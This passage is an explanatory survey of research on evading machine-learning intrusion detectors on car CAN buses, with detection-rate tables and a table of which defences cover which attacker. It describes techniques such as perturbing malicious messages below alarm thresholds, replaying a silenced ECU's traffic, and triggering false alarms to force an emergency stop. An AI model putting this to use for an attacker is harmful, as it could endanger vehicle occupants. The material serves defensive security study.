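In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) attacked six intrusion detection systems. Some compress and reconstruct recent messages, while others predict the next message. They raise an alarm when the model's output differs too much from the real message. The researchers changed the values in malicious messages step by step until the difference fell below the alarm threshold.

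The study compared white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers. The grey-box attacker had the detector's training data but not the model. The black-box attacker had neither and trained a surrogate model on other recordings. The table's second column covers DeepFool, the method that lowered detection most, and the last two columns give the share of malicious messages detected, averaged over all the methods.

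| Attacker | Fall in detection with DeepFool | Still detected by CANdito | Still detected by a small predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 30.9 points | 71% | 47% |
| Grey-box | 10.4 points | 72% | 64% |
| Black-box | 10.4 points | 73% | 64% |

Having the training data hardly helped an attacker who did not know the model. But detectors failed badly in some tests, which the averages don't show. In one black-box test with false engine-speed messages, detection fell from 100% to 15% on five of the six detectors. CANdito, the most complex of the six, still caught every message.

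Longari and colleagues split each set of recordings in two, so the black-box attacker's surrogate learned from the same car as the target. A real attacker might lack that advantage. However, *Leveraging Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations*, by Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, cites a study in which the surrogate and the target learned from different datasets. The attack still lowered one detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, from 95% to 38%, and another's from 97% to 79%.

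Altering the messages sometimes made them easier to detect. The simplest detector examines one message at a time, so it missed almost every exact copy of earlier traffic. Once the attacker changed the copies, they no longer matched normal messages, and the detector caught about 7% of them in one black-box test. In some grey-box results, detection rates rose much more, by 12 to 17 percentage points, even though the average change to the messages rounds to zero. Changes that small are unlikely to have caused the increases, which may come partly from how the researchers calculated the averages.

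Hiding an attack can also make it harmless. In several cases, the altered values were so close to the normal ones that the attack had almost no effect. An attacker may not need to alter anything, though. When the attacker silenced an ECU and replayed its earlier messages unchanged, even CANdito detected only 36% of the replayed messages.

Timing makes the method harder to use in a moving car. Longari and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker could prepare a sequence in advance and insert it when similar traffic appeared. This worked well for two of the twelve message types, both of which had slowly changing values, and rarely for the rest. They had no test vehicle, so they used recorded traffic, which could not react to the false messages.

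An attacker can also exploit a detector by causing false alarms. Hossain (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, found that altering harmless and malicious messages could cause both false alarms and missed attacks. If every alarm triggers an emergency stop, an attacker can use the detector to stop the car. Some detectors give many false alarms even when no one is trying to manipulate them. In one of the tests by Longari and colleagues, about 71% of a small predictor's alarms were false before any attempt to evade it.

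Adversarial training can help. Longari and colleagues cite a study in which an attack on an in-vehicle Ethernet detector cut detection to 2% and adversarial training restored it to nearly 98%. They warn that this training could increase false alarms in a car.

Barletta and colleagues tried to slow the attacker down. They ran the ZOO query attack on three types of detector built from decision trees, and found that adding trees clearly lengthened the attack on two of them. For one of these, their fitted line implies that altering 92,270 messages would take about 6 hours with 10 trees and 37 hours with 100, though they estimated these totals from roughly the first five minutes. Even with 100 trees, the attack would take only about 1.4 seconds per message on an ordinary desktop processor. ZOO relies on the detector's confidence scores, so keeping those scores off the shared network may be a better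 defence than adding trees, although attacks that use only the detector's labels would still be possible.

A CAN detector covers only part of the problem. If a pasted stop sign makes the driving computer request braking, the request is a genuine message from the right ECU, and its value may be normal.

### Which attacker does each defence cover?

The table assumes that the attacker holds only the position named in each column. "Inside the driving computer" means full control of its software.

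| Defence | On the camera link | On the link carrying the object list | Inside the driving computer | With a bench unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecOC | Stops changes and replay if the camera data use it | Stops changes and replay, but not reading | No protection | Little protection |
| MACsec or CANsec | Stops outsiders, but not key holders or a compromised switch | Same; encryption also prevents outsiders from reading | No protection | Little protection |
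| Camera protection from sensor to chip | Stops changes to the protected parts | No protection | No protection | Makes it harder to feed in chosen images |
| Narrow permissions | No protection | No protection | Limits one compromised program, but not full control | Little protection |
| Labels without scores | No effect on false scenes | Slows queries | No protection | Slows queries if the attacker can read only the labels |
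| Detection of near-copies | May notice queries, but may confuse them with normal video | No protection | No protection | Weak, because the attacker can restart the unit |
| Adversarial training | Helps against small changes, but not false scenes | No protection | No protection | Makes the search harder |
| Other sensors and maps | Can expose false scenes | Can expose false objects if the check comes later | Only if the check runs elsewhere | No protection during preparation |
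| Separate fallback controller | Can prevent some collisions, but not false stops | Same | Same, if it has its own sensor and connection to the brakes | No protection during preparation |
| Learned detector on the CAN bus | No protection | Only if the list travels over that bus | May notice unusual commands | The attacker can study the detector too |
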